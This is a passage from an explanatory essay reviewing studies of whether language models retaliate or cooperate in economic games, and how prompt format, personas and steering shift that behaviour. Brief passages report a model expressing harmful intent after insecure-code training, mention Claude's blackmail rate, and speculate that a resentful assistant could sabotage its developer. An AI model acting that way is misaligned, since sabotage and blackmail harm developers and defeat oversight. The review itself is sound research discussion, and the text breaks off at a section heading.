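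GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of its moves with the prose version but in only 23% with the bullet list, which reduced its average payoff by about 1.5 points per round. It cooperated in 97% with the table, so the drop seems to come from the list format rather than from structured formatting in general. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate was 78 percentage points lower with the bullet list than with prose, but only 14 points lower with the table. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was 36 points lower with either format. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate barely changed with the list and was 8 points lower with the table.

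The wording of the three personas differs slightly. The bullet list and the table both end with the instruction "Stay strategic and competitive", while the prose mentions competitiveness in passing. This might explain part of Gemini's drop, but it can't explain GPT-5.2's, because GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as much with the table as with the prose. The program also recorded a defection whenever it couldn't read a model's answer after one retry, so a format that produced more garbled answers would appear to increase defection.

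Ye and colleagues then kept the prose persona and changed the description of the game. In a moralized version, they replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. GPT-5.2 cooperated 19 points more often than with the standard version, and DeepSeek 2 points more. Claude and Gemini showed no significant change.

A third version described cooperating as "safer but vulnerable" and defecting as riskier but potentially more rewarding. Claude cooperated 3 percentage points more often with this wording and DeepSeek 7 percentage points less, while the changes in the other two models were not significant. The description is wrong for this game. Defecting is the safer move within a round because it earns at least 1 point, whereas cooperating can earn 0. A model may miss this error if it relies on the description instead of working through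 the payoffs.

The format of the game's history significantly changed only GPT-5.2's cooperation. This format seems the most relevant to retaliation, because a model learns from the history that its partner has betrayed it. The researchers presented past rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without a summary of how often each side had cooperated. GPT-5.2's largest significant difference was 6 points, between a plain table and plain sentences. Gemini's cooperation varied by up to 14 points, but not significantly.

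### Does interaction between models make small differences bigger?

A small change in a prompt could have a large effect if two players react to each other. Suppose a bullet list in the prompt makes a model slightly more likely to defect in the first round. If its partner retaliates and the model retaliates in turn, one extra defection could disrupt cooperation in all ten rounds.

To test for such growth, Ye and colleagues also had each model play four fixed opponents, which always cooperated, always defected, moved at random or copied the model's last move. For each opponent, they took the size of the difference in cooperation between two persona formats, ignoring its direction, and averaged the four sizes. They call the result S(fixed). S(LLM) is the same difference when the model plays a copy of itself. The amplification is

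A = S(LLM) − S(fixed).

The table gives both quantities in percentage points.

| Model | List or prose, fixed opponents | List or prose, copy of itself | Table or prose, fixed opponents | Table or prose, copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 75 | 59 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 78 | 43 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 36 | 7 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

When models played a copy of themselves instead of a fixed opponent, the difference between the list and prose versions of the persona grew in three models and shrank in DeepSeek. But in GPT-5.2 and Claude, the difference between the table and prose versions went the other way. It was large against fixed opponents and much smaller against a copy. So interaction doesn't generally make a model more sensitive to its prompt, and its effect can reverse between two formats of the same persona. The changes for game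 descriptions and history formats were smaller and also went in both directions.

Retaliation could explain some of the amplification, but Ye and colleagues report only cooperation and payoffs, not how often a model defected after its partner did. The choice of fixed opponents could also produce amplification without retaliation. Three of the four don't respond to the model's moves, so a model that plays to maximize its points should defect against them in any format, which leaves less room for its behavior to differ between formats.

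In self-play, GPT-5.2's results differed by 1 point between the table and prose formats, but self-play can hide differences in retaliation. When two copies cooperate from the start, neither has a defection to respond to. The fixed opponents do defect, and against them GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two formats.

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reports something similar for two other social dilemmas where the prompt had a choice already filled in. How strongly models stuck to that default depended more on the wording of the default line than on the model. The effect was weaker when the line was phrased as permission and stronger when it was phrased as an instruction. By contrast, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that the models' characteristic behavior was stable across their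 robustness checks, although GPT-4 played differently when given more information about its opponent. However, they tested older models, and behavior that is stable under one set of rewordings may change under another.

### Generosity when nobody can punish

The dictator game measures giving without fear of punishment, since the other player has no say. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) used it to test system prompts in *Benevolent Dictators?*. They gave eight models an empty system prompt, three very short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four long ones based on those of DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. To keep results from depending on one phrasing, they wrote ten neutral versions of the question and asked each ten times.

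Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. The short system prompts mostly made little difference. DeepSeek's long prompt made several models more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Grok's did too, but Claude's had no significant effect. The researchers list Llama 3 both as more generous and as not significantly changed, so its result is unclear.

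Tiny changes in wording also affected some models. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin", and the amount it gave also varied between the ten neutral phrasings. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an equal split throughout. Each model converted its own open-ended answers into the final numbers, which could have added errors in the weaker models.

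A system prompt that makes a model more generous does not necessarily make it less punitive. As with kind and fair-minded personas, a prompt that encouraged kindness might reduce punishment and one that stressed fairness might increase it, even if both led to equal splits in the dictator game.

### A game disguised as currency trading

In *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), Cook, Kazinnik and other economists at the Federal Reserve and Stanford tried several ways to make models less generous. They mainly used open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In their dictator game, the model always divides the money, and if the other player refuses its offer, the model keeps everything. The study's results on dividing money therefore don't show how models respond to offers.

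Most models offered about half, while Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing. Some models switched between offering almost nothing and almost half when their role changed. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended an offer of about 1% when it advised "Player A" and offered about 44% when it was Player A. Llama 4 Scout went from about 1% to 45%. However, only the adviser's prompt included a reminder that Player A wants as many points as possible, so the difference may come from that reminder rather than the role.

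The researchers also disguised the game so that models wouldn't recognize it, a technique they call prompt masking. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price anyway. The trader earns the most by offering no discount, just as the dictator in the dictator game earns the most by giving nothing.

These disguises generally moved models toward the selfish choice, especially when the people in the story were strangers or the setting was technical. In a story about a landlord deciding on a rent reduction, OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Microsoft's Phi 4 recommended cuts of about 22% and 16% for small rents. Both had recommended giving about half in the undisguised game. But Gemma 3 became more generous in the landlord story, going from nothing to about 13%.

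Cook and colleagues think masking works partly because it keeps models from recalling the academic literature on these games, and the models' written reasoning supports this. Part of the effect may come from the adviser role rather than the masking. The two Llama 4 models dropped to zero in the currency versions, where they were advisers, but both had already recommended very little as advisers in the undisguised game.

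In another version, a traveler has leftover yen to sell to either a best friend or an acquaintance. Which of them was buying made no detectable difference. By contrast, the chat between friends turned GPT-4 from a defector into a cooperator. The two studies used different models and games, and friendship was the entire setting of the chat but only one detail in the yen story, which was about exchange rates.

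Activation steering also shifted offers. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent", and used the difference between the model's activations on the paired prompts as a steering direction. Adding this direction to the activations moved offers toward zero, and subtracting it moved them toward half. Gemma 3 became egalitarian only at extreme steering strengths.

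Personas had much less effect. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional Americans, including Kayla, a warm and occasionally competitive secretary from Dallas. The choice of persona explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than 6% in any of the other six models. One model, playing an accountant, offered 45% and justified it in accounting terms. These personas were biographies with no clear instructions about fairness, so their weak effect doesn't conflict with the large drop in fair offers that explicitly selfish personalities caused.

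The researchers also fitted the Fehr-Schmidt formula to the offers and concluded that most of the models show more aversion to inequality than people do. The offers give very little information about whether the models would reject unfair ultimatum offers, because rejection depends on how much a player dislikes having less than the other player, and a divider who gives away half or less never has less.

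The study's only accept-or-reject choices come from a separate task, in which an unemployed worker gets a new wage offer every day and can take it or wait. Cook and colleagues also described the same problem as the sale of a financial asset. The lowest offer that Mistral Small 3.1 would accept was higher in the job version than in the asset version (about 230 dollars a day versus 188), but Phi 4's was lower (about 199 versus 220).

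Turning down a wage in this task doesn't hurt the employer, so it doesn't punish anyone. A story can evidently change the lowest offer a model accepts for reasons unrelated to retaliation. If a new story made a model reject more ultimatum offers, part of that increase could also be unrelated to retaliation.

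## Is retaliation that a prompt can switch on or off the model's own disposition?

Some retaliation that a prompt can switch on or off may be the model's own disposition, but the prompts that change retaliation the most provide the weakest evidence of one. A model that starts rejecting offers after reading "you are angry" shows that it can follow instructions. A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation, so we can look for one by testing which changes to the situation alter the model's behavior and which don't.

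### Instructions, reasons and cosmetic changes

Some prompt changes more or less request retaliation, such as "you are angry" or a persona that retaliates if betrayed. Others supply a possible reason for it, such as who the other player is or whether that player stole the model's ideas. The rest change only the presentation, such as turning a paragraph into a bullet list or dollars into cents, and leave the player with the same choice.

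Reacting to an instruction is a sign of obedience. Developers train these models to do what the prompt asks, so a model that played a ruthless character gently would be bad at following instructions. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), describes a similar effect in training. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary coding requests, it began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This did not happen when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The paper compares the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. A model given an anger prompt is like the child in the play, because it has been asked to act a part.

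The limits of a prompt's effect are more informative. With an anger prompt, GPT-4 still accepted every offer of more than half, although nothing in the prompt told it to accept those offers.

Part of what makes an act retaliation is that it responds to a reason, namely something another player did. GPT-4 came close to this in the dictator game, where it gave less to a player who had made it angry but did not give less to a bystander. A model that treated both players alike would punish more consistently, but its behavior would be less clearly retaliation.

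GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when its persona was written in prose, but mostly defected when nearly the same persona was written as a bullet list. This reaction to a cosmetic change suggests that the model has no stable preference about the outcome, because it's hard to think of one that would explain both results.

A more charitable explanation is that the new format made the model misread the game. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, writes an agent's action as

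a = π(x, ĉ)

where x is the agent's internal state, ĉ is its own estimate of the situation, and π is the rule that turns the two into an action. Two agents with the same π can behave differently because one of them got ĉ wrong. Some models in the payoff-scaling experiment may have made this kind of mistake by reading penalties as rewards. A format effect is therefore good evidence against a stable preference only if the model understood the game in both formats.

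Many prompts combine these kinds of change. The plagiarism prompt includes a culprit as well as an emotion, and the chat between friends includes a goal as well as a setting. When such a prompt changes a model's behavior, it isn't clear whether the model was obeying an instruction or responding to a reason.

### Two models that reject half the time

Suppose model A rejects a low offer half the time under every wording of the prompt, while model B always rejects it under half of the wordings and never under the others. Both reject it 50% of the time on average, so a study that reports only the average would not show the difference.

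The variance between wordings can. Write p for the rejection rate under one wording and p̄ for the average over all wordings. The variance between wordings is the average of (p − p̄)². For A it is 0. For B, every wording is 0.5 away from the average, so it is 0.25. The rest of the variation is randomness within each wording, and the two parts always add up to the total:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + average of (p − p̄)²

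For A this is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, and for B it is 0.25 = 0 + 0.25. Dividing the last term by the total gives the share of the variation that comes from the wording, which is 0% for A and 100% for B. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98%, 97% and 23% of the time with its prose, table and bullet-list personas, and the same calculation gives a share of about 62%.

A model can have a high share because it retaliates. Suppose a model C always rejects the offer if a person chose it and never if a coin toss did. Its variance between those prompts is 0.25, the same as B's, but C is behaving as a retaliator should. The calculation is therefore only useful if researchers do it separately for instructions, reasons and cosmetic changes. A's score of zero doesn't show that it retaliates, since it might reject fair offers just as often.

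Setting the temperature to 0 can make a nearly indifferent model look like B. Suppose the probability of "reject" is 52% under half of the wordings and 48% under the rest. At a temperature of 1, the variance between wordings is 0.0004 and the model is almost indistinguishable from A. At temperature 0, the model always gives the more likely answer, so it rejects every time under half of the wordings and never under the others, which raises the variance to 0.25.

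Small samples also exaggerate the effect of wording. With 40 runs per wording, A's observed rejection rates would typically differ from 50% by about 8 percentage points by chance alone.

### Whose disposition would it be?

A model might keep retaliating despite cosmetic changes to the prompt and stop when the reason to retaliate is removed. Even then, it would be unclear what the tendency belongs to, because the same network can play both an angry buyer and the seller the buyer walks away from.

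One answer is that the tendency to retaliate belongs only to a character the model is playing. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as role-playing, and that the network behind it maintains many possible characters without committing to one. They illustrate this with twenty questions, a game in which a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may name a different object each time the user regenerates its final answer, all of them consistent with the answers it has already given.

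Much of the evidence on retaliation fits the role-play view. The observers in *Outraged AI* were playing people like the man from Wuxi, and a vengeful persona's choices reflect the network's prediction of how a vengeful person would behave. Role-play is a weaker explanation for patterns that remain when the prompt assigns no character. DeepSeek-V3, for example, punished nearly every unfair split with or without a persona. It could have been playing a helpful chatbot when it had no persona, but if a model returns to the same character whenever the prompt asks for no other, there is a fairly good case for calling that character the model's own.

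Marks and colleagues defend a version of this idea. In their account, a network learns to simulate many kinds of people, fictional characters and machines by learning to predict text. Later training on conversations refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant and which users mostly interact with. They think it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's goals, as readers talk about the goals of a character in a novel, even if it is doubtful whether the network itself has goals.

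Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' activations that they call the Assistant axis. The Assistant lies at one extreme, close to helpful professionals. Steering a model toward the other end seems to make it stop identifying as an AI. The axis exists before conversational training, when it represents people who resemble the Assistant. Emotional conversations can also move a model away from the Assistant's end without any steering. An anger prompt might do the same, and any extra retaliation would then be poor evidence about the model's default character.

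Another result suggests that the Assistant's preferences affect more than its own replies. The researchers wrote a user's message that assigned Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and the sides of the coin swapped, the model gave a higher probability to the side that led to the task it preferred. The same network before conversational training typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

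The coin experiment did not test retaliation, but Marks and colleagues also discuss revenge. They suggest that if the Assistant believed people had mistreated it, for example by making it do menial work it never agreed to, the network might portray it as resentful, and it could then sabotage its developer out of revenge. They cite no case of this happening. Such a case would be striking because nobody would have prompted the model to be angry.

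They are also unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behavior. At one extreme, the Assistant is a mask worn by an alien agent with its own goals. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. A middle possibility is that one character plays another and its own traits show through. That could explain why GPT-4 held back under an anger prompt while GPT-3.5 rejected every offer, although GPT-4 may simply have understood the offers better.

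Requiring a fixed character may be too strict a test of whether a disposition is the model's own. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, because it would break without the foam. A steel cup with a bomb inside that goes off at the slightest tap will shatter when tapped, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, a kind persona might hide a model's tendency to retaliate, and an anger prompt might produce retaliation in a model that has no such tendency. The model's disposition would then be the full set of conditions under which it retaliates.

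The weakness of this position is that one can write such a list for any behavior. "Cooperates if the persona is in prose, defects if it's in bullet points" describes GPT-5.2 fairly accurately in that experiment. A list describes a disposition to retaliate only if its conditions concern what other players did.

Zare instead holds that current language models have functional emotions, like those that affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate, but no character. Character, in the sense Zare takes from Aristotle, requires an agent to have something of its own at stake, a history that accumulates, and a model of itself that connects this history to lasting values.

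History matters to resentment because resentment involves a remembered injury. In the repeated games, the record of the injury is a line in the prompt, and deleting that line removes the grievance. Zare counts such a record as the agent's own memory only if it changes how the agent evaluates things afterwards.

The ultimatum game has trouble meeting the requirement about stakes, because a model can ignore a line of text about losing 20 tokens and a later line can contradict it. An empty battery, by contrast, stops a robot from acting. Zare accepts that a text-based system could meet the requirement if its internal variables really limited what it could do next.

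These requirements seem reasonable for virtue and vice, but a disposition requires much less. A program that plays tit-for-tat has a stable disposition to retaliate, though it has nothing at stake and stores only the last move. A language model could therefore lack character in Aristotle's sense and still have a tendency to retaliate that persists when the prompt is reworded. Zare notes that researchers haven't systematically tested whether representations of emotion persist under rewording either.

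### How easily do people change?

Prompt effects would be weaker evidence against a model having its own disposition to retaliate if people's retaliation changed just as easily. People's emotions do affect how often they reject unfair offers, but the best-measured effects are small. In *Negative incidental emotions augment fairness sensitivity*, Liu, Chai and Yu (2016) showed people a photograph of a face before each of 54 offers and asked them to identify its gender. People rejected 48% of unfair offers after neutral faces and 51% to 53% after sad, fearful, disgusted or angry ones. Happy and surprised faces had no significant effect.

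People rejected only 1–3% of fair offers in the experiments with negative faces. So, unlike the anger prompt in GPT-3.5, these faces mainly made people harsher toward unfair proposers. However, Liu and colleagues checked whether participants recognized the emotions in the photographs, but not whether they felt them.

People in a bad mood also consider who is to blame. In *Disgust selectively modulates reciprocal fairness in economic interactions*, Moretti and di Pellegrino (2010) found that disgust made people reject unfair offers from another person more often, but not those from a computer. By contrast, the source of the anger did not change GPT-3.5's decisions as a responder.

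The results in humans are mixed. Katia Harlé and Alan Sanfey reported in 2007 that sadness made people reject more unfair offers, but Moretti and di Pellegrino found no significant effect. In *Pecunia olet*, 240 people received an offer of €2 out of €10, half of them in a room with a disgusting smell. Those in the smelly room accepted more often, perhaps because they blamed the smell for the disgust they felt at the offer. A review, *The Influence of Emotion on Fairness-Related Decision Making*, nevertheless concludes that negative emotions lead to more rejections, while positive ones reduce them or make no difference.

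The timing of the decision can matter more than a passing mood. Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020), in *Frustration and anger in the Ultimatum Game*, tested a theory in which anger comes from disappointed expectations. The proposer could choose a default split, which took effect automatically, or make a greedy offer, which the responder could reject. In the theory, a responder's frustration is

F = max(0, expected payoff − payoff from accepting)

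and a more frustrated responder is more willing to lose money to hurt the proposer. Responders who have to decide before they know whether the greedy offer will come can't be frustrated yet. As the theory predicts, people who decided in advance accepted the greedy offer 73–79% of the time, compared with 51–57% for people who had actually received it. But raising the responder's payoff in the default split from €8 to €11, which should have increased frustration, had no significant effect.

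This result makes it harder to say which changes are cosmetic. Deciding in advance leads to the same payoffs as deciding on the spot, so the Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts no difference, but the theory of frustration gives a good reason for one. A model that reacted to this change would therefore look unstable under the Fehr-Schmidt formula but sensible under the theory of frustration.

People also consider what else the proposer could have offered. Aina and colleagues cite an experiment by Falk and colleagues in which 44% of people rejected an offer of 2 out of 10 when the proposer could have offered 5 instead, but 27% rejected it when the only alternative was to offer 8.

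The name of a game can also have a large effect on cooperation. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the first round, roughly a third cooperated when it was called the "Wall Street Game" and two thirds when it was called the "Community Game". Dormitory advisers had picked out students they thought especially likely to cooperate or defect, but their picks barely predicted what the students did. When both players know the name, though, each can use it to guess what the other will do, so it isn't purely cosmetic.

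Stakes affect people too. In the Indian experiment that Polachek and colleagues copied, Steffen Andersen and colleagues found that rejections approached zero as the stakes rose. *Money talks* also reports fewer rejections of unfair offers at higher stakes. This makes sense for people because they keep the money, but nothing similar explains Grok's erratic response to payoff scaling.

The table compares some of these effects with effects on models. The odds ratio is the factor by which the change multiplies the odds of the behavior.

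| Change | What it affected | Before → after | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: angry face instead of neutral | Rejection of unfair offers | 48% → 53% | 1.2 |
| People: proposer could have offered 5 instead of 8 | Rejection of 2 out of 10 | 27% → 44% | 2.1 |
| People: received the greedy offer instead of deciding in advance | Rejection of the greedy offer | 24% → 46% | 2.6 |
| People: "Community" instead of "Wall Street" | Cooperation | about 33% → 67% | about 4 |
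| GPT-3.5: friends instead of business | Cooperation | 9% → 32% | 4.8 |
| LLaMa-2: friends instead of business | Cooperation | 3% → 91% | about 330 |
| GPT-5.2: prose instead of bullet list | Cooperation | 23% → 98% | about 160 |
| GPT-3.5: anger prompt instead of none | Rejection of all offers | 68% → 99.9% | about 470 |

The friendly story affected GPT-3.5 about as much as the name of the game affected people. The other effects on models are far larger. Odds ratios grow quickly near 0% and 100%, and low temperatures push models toward those extremes, so their exact values mean little. But none of these human results shows a change as large as the 75-point change from a bullet list.

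The anger comparison is a bit unfair to GPT-3.5, which was told that it was angry and that this could affect its choices. The people who looked at faces were told neither. For a better comparison, researchers could ask people to play an angry responder, and those people might well reject every offer too.

Psychologists had a similar argument about human personality. Walter Mischel pointed out in 1968 that people's scores on a trait rarely correlated above about 0.3 with what they did in a particular situation, so the trait usually accounted for no more than about 9% of the variation in behavior. Some psychologists replied that traits are much better at predicting a person's average behavior over many situations. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later proposed that people have fairly stable if-then patterns of behavior. One child may become aggressive when an adult scolds him but not when other children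 tease him, and another may do the reverse.

Models could have dispositions of this kind despite large prompt effects. In the dark-personality experiment, the choice of model accounted for 42% of the variation among responders, much more than Mischel's 9%. However, those responders all faced the same €8 offer, which makes consistency easier. Cosmetic changes to the prompt, such as a bullet list, are the bigger difficulty because they aren't something another player does to the model, in the way that other people scold or tease a child.

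### Betrayal without an anger prompt

Two studies from 2026 staged a betrayal without telling the model that it was angry. The main experiments in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) used fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-6 Astra. Eight agents, in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold, first divided points among one another for ten rounds. Then, in a scripted continuation, two named members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest of the group went along. Afterwards, the agent divided ten points and could keep as many as it wanted.

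After an ordinary history, most models kept fewer than 3 of the 10 points. After the betrayal, 13 of the 15 models kept 8 or 9, even though the group members who could have received the points had not led the attack. Chen describes the reaction as withdrawal because the models didn't give the points to the other group instead. In a version with three groups, agents could give up 3 of their 10 points to leave. In 14 of the 15 models, 92% to 100% of agents left after a betrayal, and in 13 models none left without one.

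When betrayed agents had to divide points between a culprit and an uninvolved member of the culprit's group, agents in 14 models gave the culprit about 0 out of 10. In the stronger models, culprits still got almost nothing fifteen neutral rounds later, even if they had apologized or returned the points.

These agents could withhold points and keep them, but they couldn't take revenge by giving up their own points to reduce someone else's. We therefore can't conclude from this design that models prefer withdrawal to revenge.

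A separate test came a little closer to measuring retaliation. Agents could give up one point to publicly disavow a group member who had cheated, though this took no points from the cheater. For 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, 96–100% of agents disavowed the cheater. Among the three Claude models that Chen also tested, Haiku 4.5 always did so, Sonnet 5.5 did so 12% of the time and Opus 5.5 never did.

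Chen finds no fixed disposition to favor one's own group and concludes that the models conform to the behavior they have seen. In all fifteen models, when a scripted history showed an agent's group favoring the other group, the agent also favored the other group. But doing what one's group does is a conditional disposition, and these results suggest a fairly stable one.

GPT-6 Astra's default behavior made it look more committed to equality than it was. In the live games, it split the points equally in 590 of 592 answers, but after a scripted history in which each group favored itself, it gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other. Its equal splits in the live games had created a history that it then continued.

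Claude Opus 5.5 favored the other group by 3.2 points after seeing its own group do so, but favored its own group by only 0.8 points after seeing each group favor itself. A trained default character could explain why it followed the first norm and resisted the second.

In the nine stronger models, favoritism based on shared history persisted under all four prompt wordings that Chen tried. In GPT-4.1 mini, it fell from 3.8 points to about zero when the prompt was in plain prose. This check covered only favoritism, so it's unclear whether the reaction to betrayal would also persist if the prompt were reworded.

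Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, staged a much smaller betrayal. Two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro repeatedly chose how much to produce, and producing more lowered the price for both. An agent that produces x while the other produces y earns

x(15 − x − y)

Each agent earns 25 if both play selfishly and produce 5 each, and about 28.1 if both hold back to 3.75. The agents had reached 3.75 when the researchers raised one agent's output to 5.625. The other agent retaliated by producing 5. The researchers then cut the first agent's output to 2.5, and the other agent went back to 3.75.

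Yao and colleagues describe this as retaliation followed by forgiveness, but most of the retaliation was in the agent's own interest. The most profitable reply to an output of 5.625 is about 4.69. By producing 5 instead, the agent gave up about 0.1 in profit and reduced its rival's profit by about 1.8. Only the output above 4.69 was costly retaliation, and even that may have been a return to the standard selfish output of 5.

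The agent gave up more earnings by forgiving. Against an output of 2.5, it could have earned the most by producing 6.25. By returning to 3.75, it earned 6.25 less in that round, although it could recover the loss later if cooperation resumed. In the last round of another run, when there was no future cooperation to protect, the agent stopped both cooperating and punishing. This suggests that it had punished to restore cooperation, not because it held a grudge.

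The retaliation may also not have been the model's default behavior. A prompt for a different game in the paper instructs the agent to punish exploitation by bidding high in the next round. Yao and colleagues don't specify which prompt they used in the betrayal test.

The two studies gave the culprits different roles, which may explain why they seem to disagree about forgiveness. Gemini had to keep playing with its rival and could benefit from making peace. Chen's agents chose between a culprit and someone who had done nothing wrong, so giving the culprit nothing is weak evidence of a lasting grudge.

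### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would independently vary the model's instructions, its reasons to retaliate and cosmetic details. Researchers would give the model low and fair offers from a person or a random device, with and without an anger prompt, in a dozen formats. They would sample at a temperature of 1 and check that the model understood the payoffs. A model with a disposition to retaliate should reject low offers much more often when they come from a person than when they come from the device, and its rejection rates should barely vary between formats.

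If the anger prompt widened that gap, it would be strengthening a tendency the model already had, as disgust seems to do in people. If the prompt made the model reject everything, it would be overriding that tendency.

Researchers could give several models the same detailed persona to test whether a model is only playing a role or its trained default character also affects its behavior. If only the persona matters, models that understand it equally well should reject roughly the same offers. If the default character also matters, the models that reject the most offers without a persona should still reject the most with one.

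The coin experiment could also test for retaliation. A user's message would say that a coin flip decides whether the model accepts or rejects a stingy offer, and would end just before the result. If the model favored the side of the coin that leads to rejection, but the same network before conversational training did not, the model's preference would extend beyond the replies it writes as a responder. Researchers would have to swap heads and tails, and include fair offers to rule out a general preference for rejecting.

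Researchers could also test the default character by training a model to punish free riders in one game. The account by Marks and colleagues predicts that the model would become more punitive in other games too, unless the training prompts had explicitly asked it to punish. If the effect stayed within the original game whether or not the prompts asked for punishment, that would count against their account.

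Evaluating Zare's position requires a test of memory, including whether a system distinguishes events in its own history from events it has only read about. Chen's results are weak evidence of this distinction, since agents that watched a groupmate being targeted lost about half as much attachment to their group as the victims did. But both victims and onlookers had the events in their prompts.

A stricter test would give an agent with long-term memory a bad experience with one partner, then bring the partner back weeks later without describing that experience in any later prompt. A model with fixed weights and no separate memory would have to treat the partner as a stranger. If the agent retaliated, the grievance would have come from its own memory rather than from a prompt.

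## Can an opponent believe a threat of retaliation that a prompt can remove?

An opponent has good reason to believe a prompted model's threat only if the opponent knows what the prompt contains and nobody can change it after the opponent has moved. But whoever deploys the model can usually edit the prompt at any time and usually keeps it private. Human anger is harder to switch off or hide, which is why some economists think it makes threats more believable.

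### Why a temper can be useful

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller won't believe a plain refusal to go higher, because the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

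Anger could serve the same purpose as the bet. Jack Hirshleifer proposed this in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarizes Frank as arguing that anger makes people punish a cheat even when they would decide against it if they calculated calmly. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells Frank's example of a farmer whose neighbor lets cattle stray into his wheat. A lawsuit would cost more than the damage, so the neighbor has little to fear from a calm farmer. But if the farmer is known for his temper, the neighbor might keep the cattle out for fear that he would sue anyway.

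The farmer's temper deters the neighbor only if the farmer can't calm down at will, since otherwise he would do so as soon as he saw the lawyer's bill. The neighbor also has to know about the temper before letting the cattle out.

*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) tests the theory that visible anger makes a threat more believable. People divided a dollar in an ultimatum game after seeing a message and a short video from the responder, who was played by an actress. She demanded either 50% or 70%, with an angry or a neutral face. The angry face raised offers when she demanded 70%, because proposers had reason to doubt that she would reject anything lower. It made no difference when she demanded 50%, presumably because people already expected her to reject less than half. The result supports the theory, but it also shows that a trained person can fake the anger,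 and if everyone could, proposers would have no reason to give in.

In *Emotions as strategic signals*, Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel argue that Frank relies on the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", in which a rational player adopts a policy of passing up certain gains and then sticks to it. They regard the objections to this idea as devastating. The obvious difficulty is explaining why a rational player would stick to the policy once breaking it is to their advantage. One can reply that an angry person isn't following a policy and may be unable to stop, but an operator who can delete the word "angry" from the prompt can't make that reply.

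The model can't delete its own system prompt, so in one sense its anger is even less voluntary than a person's. But the operator can remove the prompt in seconds. The prompt's effect on the model may also be weak. In tests by Mozikov and colleagues, anger stopped affecting how GPT-4 divided money once the model had to write out its reasoning.

An opponent also normally sees only a prompted model's messages, and the model can write "I am furious" under any prompt, so the messages are weak evidence that it will retaliate. They may still work for a while. The sellers in Luca and colleagues' study cut their prices about twice as fast for angry buyers, but they had no reason in that study to suspect a bluff.

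### Dividing a pie of 10

Suppose a proposer divides a pie of 10 in whole units and must offer at least 1. A neutral responder accepts any offer. An angry one rejects offers below 4, like a Fehr-Schmidt responder with an α of 2. The proposer assigns probability p to the responder being angry.

An offer of 4 is safe and leaves the proposer with 6. An offer of 1 leaves 9 if the responder is neutral and nothing if it is angry, so it is worth 9(1 − p) on average. Offers of 2 and 3 carry the same risk for less money. The proposer therefore offers 4 only if

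6 > 9(1 − p), which means p > 1/3.

The proposer will therefore raise the offer from 1 to 4 even if it puts the chance that the responder is angry at just over one third. The responder then gains 3 without rejecting anything.

However, even a threat of anger that the proposer fully believes is useless unless the responder reliably accepts offers that are good enough. GPT-3.5 with an anger prompt rejected practically every offer. Against a responder like that, offering 4 is no safer than offering 1, so the proposer does best to offer 1 and hope that the responder is neutral.

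If the operator can edit the prompt after an offer arrives, the proposer can offer 1 even knowing that the model is angry. The angry model would reject the offer, leaving the operator with 0. If the operator deletes the anger from the prompt, the model accepts and the operator gets 1, so a self-interested operator deletes it. A proposer who foresees this offers 1, because the model's threat to reject is no more credible than a selfish responder's threat under subgame perfection.

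In practice, the operator might not notice the offer in time to remove the model's anger. If the operator removes it with probability e, an offer of 1 gives the proposer an average of 9e, so the threat still deters that offer as long as e is below two thirds. The threat is therefore more credible from a model that answers within a second, with nobody watching, than from one whose operator reviews each offer. Schelling makes a similar point about a messenger who carries a final offer and is too far away to receive new instructions before time runs out.

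### The threat belongs to the operator

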